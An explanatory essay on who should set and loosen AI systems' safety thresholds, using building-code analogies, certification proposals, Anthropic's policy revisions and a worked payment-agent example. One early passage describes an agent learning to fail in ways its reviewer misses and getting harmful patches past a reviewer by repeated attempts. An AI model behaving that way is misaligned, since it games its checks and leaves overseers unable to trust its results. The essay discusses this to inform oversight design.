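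Misuse can get past a filter that is working as intended. If the developer calibrated the filter on single requests, a user might divide a harmful project into ten requests, each harmless on its own. The equivalent in a building is overloading a floor. Errors in use made up only 8 percent of the Dutch newspaper cases and 3 percent of the arbitration cases, but the share is probably higher for general-purpose AI, because its users decide what it is for.

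A setting can also fail when people use the system outside the conditions in which the developer tested it. For example, a filter calibrated on written answers may not recognise a dangerous computer command. People are more likely to make this mistake after earlier success. The contractors extending a football stadium in Enschede in 2011 had successfully completed another extension there in 2008. The new roof collapsed during construction and killed two people, and the Dutch Safety Board listed unjustified trust among the causes.

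The measured loss can become misleading when an AI system learns to reduce it. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks and penalises only the failures that a reviewer notices, the agent may learn to fail in ways that the reviewer misses. Overman and Bayati's algorithm controls only reported failures, so it could keep their rate at the target while the true failure rate rises.

An agent can get harmful work past a reviewer without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a reviewer wrongly passes 1 percent of harmful software patches, and a system writes 300 versions of a harmful patch and keeps any that pass. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one version will pass.

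Tests have a better effect on building materials than on AI systems. According to the Joint Research Centre, one source of hidden safety is that producers aim for higher quality than the code requires so that they won't fail the acceptance test. The surest way to pass a test that crushes samples of concrete is to make stronger concrete. An AI system, however, can pass a reviewer's test either by doing less harm or by doing harm that the reviewer can't see.

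### Can a stricter setting compensate?

A larger margin can absorb a small error. If a builder leaves out a tenth of the dowels in a joint and its strength falls in proportion, a factor of safety of 1.67 drops to 1.5. The joint in Jyväskylä had about a fifth of its dowels, which would have reduced a factor of 1.67 to 0.35 and a factor of 2 to 0.42. It would have needed a factor of 4.7 to carry its full design load.

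Doubling a penalty weight compensates for a software fault that halves every penalty score, but no weight is high enough to prevent a harmful action if the fault gives that action the same score as the fallback.

Even when a stricter setting helps, it may not be the best remedy. Suppose 1 system in 100 contains a gross error that gives it a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, and ordinary causes add a 1 in 10,000 chance for every system. A stricter setting cuts ordinary failures by 90%, but its effect on failures from gross errors depends on the error.

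| Measure | Ordinary failures per 10,000 systems | Failures from gross errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Stricter setting, which the error bypasses | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Stricter setting, which halves the danger from the error | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Original setting, with a check that finds 80% of errors | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In this invented example, the check prevents more failures than the stricter setting in either case, without making the system refuse more harmless requests. A stricter setting could also make gross errors more common, because people may switch off a filter that often blocks legitimate work.

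## Who should set and change an AI system's parameter

The authority to set an AI system's conservatism parameter could belong to its developer, the business that deploys it, the user, a standards body or a government. Someone without that authority still chooses a setting if they switch off a filter that irritates them.

### What each party knows and stands to lose

| Party | What it knows best | Why it might choose badly | Who can hold it to account |
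|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves in tests and across all customers | Strict settings lose sales, and many victims are not customers | Courts, regulators, the press |
| Deploying business | What the system is for and who uses it | It hears about blocked requests daily and seldom about harm to outsiders | Its customers, courts, the developer |
| User | Their own goals and how much they can afford to lose | They can't measure rare failures, and some of them are attackers | Mainly the ordinary law on what they do |
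| Standards body | Experience pooled from many companies | Its members share an interest in low costs | Governments that adopt its standards |
| Government | What risks the public accepts elsewhere | It has little inside information and faces political pressure | Voters and courts |

The developer has by far the most information, which is the main argument for letting it set the parameter, but it also has a conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's old safety policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds could have forced the company to pause development. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of that policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

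Few developers have put on paper who would resist such pressure. Stelling and colleagues looked for a senior executive responsible for risk in the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and the median score was zero. Seven of the 12 also scored zero on internal audit. (These scores measure what companies have written, and their practice may be better or worse.)

A business knows its own customers better than the developer does, but it may bear only a small part of the harm caused by a loose setting. Suppose loosening the setting saves a business $10,000 a year and adds $50,000 a year in expected harm, a tenth of which falls on the business. The business gains $5,000 a year, even though the total expected harm exceeds the savings by $40,000.

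Structural engineers gave much of the work of setting and changing such parameters to standards committees, but AI standards are not ready for that role. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and cover narrower systems. Levy and Perl add that nearly all of them prescribe how a company should work, not what results its system must achieve.

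A government can act for people who neither build nor use the system, and it can bind every developer at once. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a weaker trigger for safeguards, the others come under pressure to match it. They therefore want common minimums that any company may exceed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

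### How far should an agent follow its user's attitude to risk?

Users have the strongest claim to set the parameter when they alone bear the loss. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), an OpenAI-funded report, gives the example of two people planning dinner. Both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both think they have an even chance of getting a table there. One takes the chance and the other books the mediocre place. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds could not choose correctly for both.

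Averages don't capture this difference. A coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 has the same average value, 4.5, as one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001, but most people would treat the two bets very differently.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design an agent. A "proxy" copies its user's attitude to risk, much as a personal assistant learns what an employer will tolerate. The developer of an "off-the-shelf tool" fixes its attitude to risk or limits it tightly. Clatterbuck and colleagues also compare agents with professionals such as lawyers, whose clients can't release them from their profession's rules.

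The proxy suits an agent that chooses restaurants, since a bad choice affects only its user. It suits a driving agent much less well, because a passenger in a hurry would be accepting risks on behalf of pedestrians. Developers also have reason to keep some control, because a reckless agent can expose them to lawsuits and damage their reputation even if the user asked for recklessness.

Even a faithful proxy needs to know what its user's attitude is, and people are not consistent. In a famous experiment by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between two pairs of bets:

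| | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Bet B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Bet C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Bet D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Both choices offer the same exchange, an 11 percent chance of $1 million for a 10 percent chance of $5 million, so no way of valuing the money explains both if people maximise expected value. An agent that learned caution from the first choice would therefore get the second one wrong. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that people's choices in hypothetical cases don't predict what they actually do, so a questionnaire at sign-up would be a poor way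 to set the parameter.

### A public limit that engineers check

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the conditions it covers, and that engineers use RoMA, the statistical method described earlier, to check compliance.

They compare the authority's task to setting a speed limit. Engineering alone can't determine the right speed limit, because it depends on how many accidents people will accept in return for faster travel. They therefore don't want the developer to choose the AI system's limit. The authority would publish that limit and its justification before the system went into use, so that the people affected could contest it. Anyone could later repeat the test against the same limit to confirm or refute the certificate.

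The authority and the developer could also divide the limit among different dangers, weighting each by how often it arises. Suppose an automatic braking system may fail at most 10 times in a million hours. One way to divide that allowance, with invented figures, is:

| Condition | Share of driving time | Failures allowed per million hours in that condition | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
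| Glare | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 200 | 2 |
| Ordinary sensor noise | 100% | 3 | 3 |

If the system failed the test, the developer would know which condition to work on. If it encountered conditions outside the certified range, such as extreme weather, a monitor could trigger the safe fallback, which for a car might mean pulling over.

The proposal works best for a system with one job. A general-purpose model has no definite range of conditions, and Levy and Perl leave such models as an open problem. They also exclude deliberate attacks, and most disputes about language models fall under one of these two exclusions.

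Levy and Perl concede that the authority could also choose the wrong conditions, in which case the certificate would prove that the system had passed an irrelevant test. They call for public deliberation but don't otherwise specify how the authority should arrive at its figure. They say that uses such as emergency medical triage have no accident record to start from and no agreed acceptable failure rate.

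Their braking example shows how easily a limit can go wrong. The limit is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour of operation, but the test gives a probability for each altered image. A camera taking 10 pictures a second would take 36,000 in an hour. If a single misread picture counted as a failure, and the errors were independent, a system that just passed would fail about once in 28,000 hours.

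These are good reasons to doubt the test, but most are not objections to the division of labour. An authority could set a limit for a system whose failures are common enough to count, and the developer could use the observed violation rate, instead of RoMA, to show compliance. The value judgement would still be public, and the company that profits from a loose limit would not choose it.

### Who holds the setting today

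No single arrangement has become standard. In Gemini, the business that builds an app controls the adjustable filters, while Google controls the protections against the worst harms. The app's users can change the filters only if the business lets them.

Tesla lets drivers choose among driving styles. In early 2022, Tesla warned in its description of one style, Assertive, that the car might roll slowly through stop signs without halting. After the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, objected, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the behaviour with a software update. In October 2025 Tesla released a faster style called Mad Max, and NHTSA said it was asking the company for information. The driver chooses the setting, the manufacturer decides what each setting does, and the regulator can overrule both. In 2022 it did so without a target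 failure rate, because rolling through a stop sign is already illegal.

Anthropic instead gives different customers different safeguards. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model as in the same class as its restricted Mythos models but safe for general use. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reported that questions in high-risk areas go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that by September anyone could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 was open only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

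This division lets a vaccine laboratory do its work without loosening the filter for everyone else. The most important choice then becomes who qualifies, rather than where to set the threshold. Anthropic makes that choice, and in plans it published in October 2024, it intended to judge partners by their trustworthiness and how beneficial their use would be, both of which are hard to express as numbers.

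At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the safety policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who appoint some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

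### What the law requires

No major AI law or framework specifies an acceptable failure rate, according to Levy and Perl, who reviewed the rules in the European Union, China and the United States. The EU's AI Act does set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training computation, but it only determines which general-purpose models face extra duties.

Laws for particular industries can be stricter. A flight-control function has to meet aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, and an AI system that took over the function would have to meet it too. A European working group is still developing a way to certify neural networks for aircraft.

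Governments can overrule a developer even without setting a numerical target. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The Next Web reported that month that the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

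California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Each company therefore writes the rules that the state enforces against it, unlike with a building code, where a city gives legal force to numbers that a committee chose for everyone.

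That gives a company a reason to promise less. Many frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development, and it is often unclear who can veto a release. The EU's code of practice reduces this problem somewhat by requiring signatories to supply a framework that meets stated criteria.

### Rules for loosening a setting

Loosening a setting should be harder than tightening it, because users complain within days when a filter is too strict, but nobody may notice that it is too loose until someone gets hurt.

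Beal's image of the overgrown cliff applies here, and his point about delay matters most for AI. When failures take a long time to appear, a developer can reduce a system's conservatism several times before the first reduction has been properly tested. Developers should therefore wait at least as long between reductions as failures usually take to appear.

A public record can also discourage risky changes. Karnofsky recalls that when people at Anthropic discussed exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters work, colleagues often remarked that they would have to explain the change in the next update of a published report. Karnofsky thinks this discouraged changes that would have increased risk, without forbidding any of them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They want every framework to include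 a log of changes and the reasons for them, because outsiders otherwise can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment.

Anthropic keeps a log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect.

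One entry in Anthropic's log shows why a record is not enough. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had not designed its tests in one area to demonstrate the safety buffer the policy required. The new version of the policy extended the three-month testing deadline to six months and dropped the fixed buffer.

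Anthropic justified the two changes by saying that rushing made tests worse and that nobody could yet estimate the buffer with confidence. It also judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. All of this may be true, but the organisation that missed the requirements also judged the consequences and rewrote the rules, which a building contractor who missed a code requirement would not normally be allowed to do.

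Small revisions can also add up. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, the last five of them in under five months. Some revisions made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. Others loosened it, including a May 2025 revision that excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats one security standard had to withstand. The log includes marked-up comparisons for several minor revisions but none for version 3.0, which rewrote the whole policy. Comparing each version with the original as well as its predecessor would make gradual loosening easier to see.

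Karnofsky objects to the idea that companies should find it hard to change any commitment. The field moves quickly, and a rigid promise can tie a company to a measure that no longer helps. He wants outsiders to judge each change on its merits. His position is fair, and it is compatible with a strict rule for loosening the parameter, provided that someone other than the proposer judges the change and has the evidence to do so.

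An old calibration should not apply to a new model until the developer has repeated the tests. Levy and Perl would apply the same rule to their certificates, and would also require new tests when the conditions of use change. Anthropic's policy has a narrower trigger. Between regular risk reports, the company must publish a new analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. But retraining a filter or adding a tool, such as access to a bank account, can change what a threshold means even if the model is no more capable.

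The evidence may also be weakest when the developer needs it. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for many of the company's most objective tests to be informative. The company had to rely more on trends, which are noisy, and on its staff's impressions.

### The cyber category that Anthropic removed

In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic wrote that cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The May 2025 version still mentioned AI that could automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, and said that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the subject on 24 February 2026.

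Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that cyber operations had only been under "active assessment" and were never a formal category, so strictly speaking Anthropic had no cyber threshold to remove. They found no explanation in the new policy for the removal of cyber operations, and guess that Anthropic had come to think such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. That guess fits the policy's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's separate document on its legal duties uses a lower bar, close to the one in California's law.

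Anthropic did explain the rewrite as a whole, arguing that the total risk depends on every developer and that a company that paused alone would let less careful ones take the lead. Karnofsky added that some of the old security goals were not achievable in the time available. These are reasons for withdrawing a promise to pause, but they don't explain why a company would stop listing a danger it had promised only to study.

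Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on the day the new policy took effect. In tests, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In April the company announced that it would offer the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. Anthropic said its scaling policy had not required this decision. There is no sign that the model's abilities prompted the policy rewrite, which Karnofsky says he had sought for about a year.

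Anthropic was cautious about cyberattacks even though no rule required it. That worked in April, but a company can reverse a voluntary decision without breaking any commitment, and outsiders have no rule to check the decision against. The policy does require Anthropic to publish a discussion of a new model's risks, and a forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that the company failed to meet this requirement. Whether or not the post is right, its author could make that argument only because the requirement was written down.

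The removal does well on the previous section's test of authority, because the board approves such changes, but badly on the other tests. The policy's list of changes describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite, with a link to a summary, and Anthropic published no evidence with the policy that cyber risk had fallen. Four more revisions followed, and the July 2026 version still had no threshold for cyberattacks.

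Beal's cliff is only a partial analogy here, because he feared that committees would lower a known number step by step, whereas Anthropic never had a number. Nobody could therefore say how far the removal had moved it towards the edge.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the wider rewrite broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Williams and Freund disliked it at first but came to view it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about limits to commitments that a company won't keep. They still worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

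### An allocation for an agent that makes payments

A hypothetical agent pays bills for a bank's customers. It gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1 and holds any payment that scores above a threshold until the customer approves it. Holding the payment is the safe fallback, and a lower threshold is stricter.

A public authority sets the limit. No more than 1 payment in 10,000 may go to the wrong account or be for the wrong amount, and the agent may never send more than $5,000 without a person's approval. Together these rules keep the expected direct loss to at most 50 cents per payment. The authority doesn't choose the threshold, because a score of 0.4 would mean different things in different developers' products.

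The developer chooses the range. It tries four thresholds on 200,000 past payments whose outcomes it knows.

| Threshold | Wrong payments per 100,000 | Upper bound with 95% confidence | Payments held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 26.0 | 0.3% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 12.2 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 7.2 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4.6 | 9% |

The public limit is 10 per 100,000. A threshold of 0.6 appears to meet it, but the test is too small to show this reliably, so the developer offers banks only 0.4 and 0.2.

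The bank chooses between 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose each held payment costs the bank and its customers $1 in delay and support, and the average wrong payment loses $400. For every 100,000 payments, the total cost is $4,600 at 0.4 and $9,800 at 0.2, so the bank picks 0.4. It would have preferred 0.6, which would cost $4,200, and this is why the bank shouldn't set the range. At another bank, where the average wrong payment loses $4,000, the total is $19,000 at 0.4 and $17,000 at 0.2, so 0.2 is the better choice.

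Customers may only make the agent stricter. For example, a customer can tell it to hold every payment over $100, or every payment to a new recipient. Customers can't raise the threshold for holding payments, because a wrong payment can also hurt the bank or a landlord waiting for rent, and because a thief who took over an account would raise it first. Stricter settings can also do harm, so the app should warn customers that a held payment may arrive late.

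The developer can tighten the range at any time, but needs new evidence to loosen it. At the same failure rate, a test of 800,000 payments would bring the upper bound for 0.6 down to about 9.9, just within the limit. Customers already provide some of this evidence when they review payments that the system holds at 0.4 but would release at 0.6. Someone outside the product team checks the result, and the authority receives a dated record with the figures before and after. If customers can take 60 days to notice a wrong payment, the developer waits at least 60 days before loosening the range again, so that the results of the previous change are complete.

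When the developer builds a new model, the old parameter range no longer applies. The old model keeps running while the new one processes the same past payments and faces hired attackers. The attackers are needed because the old records contain no tricks that criminals have invented since. If wrong payments at any bank later exceed the limit, the authority can order the agent to hold every payment until the developer finds the cause.
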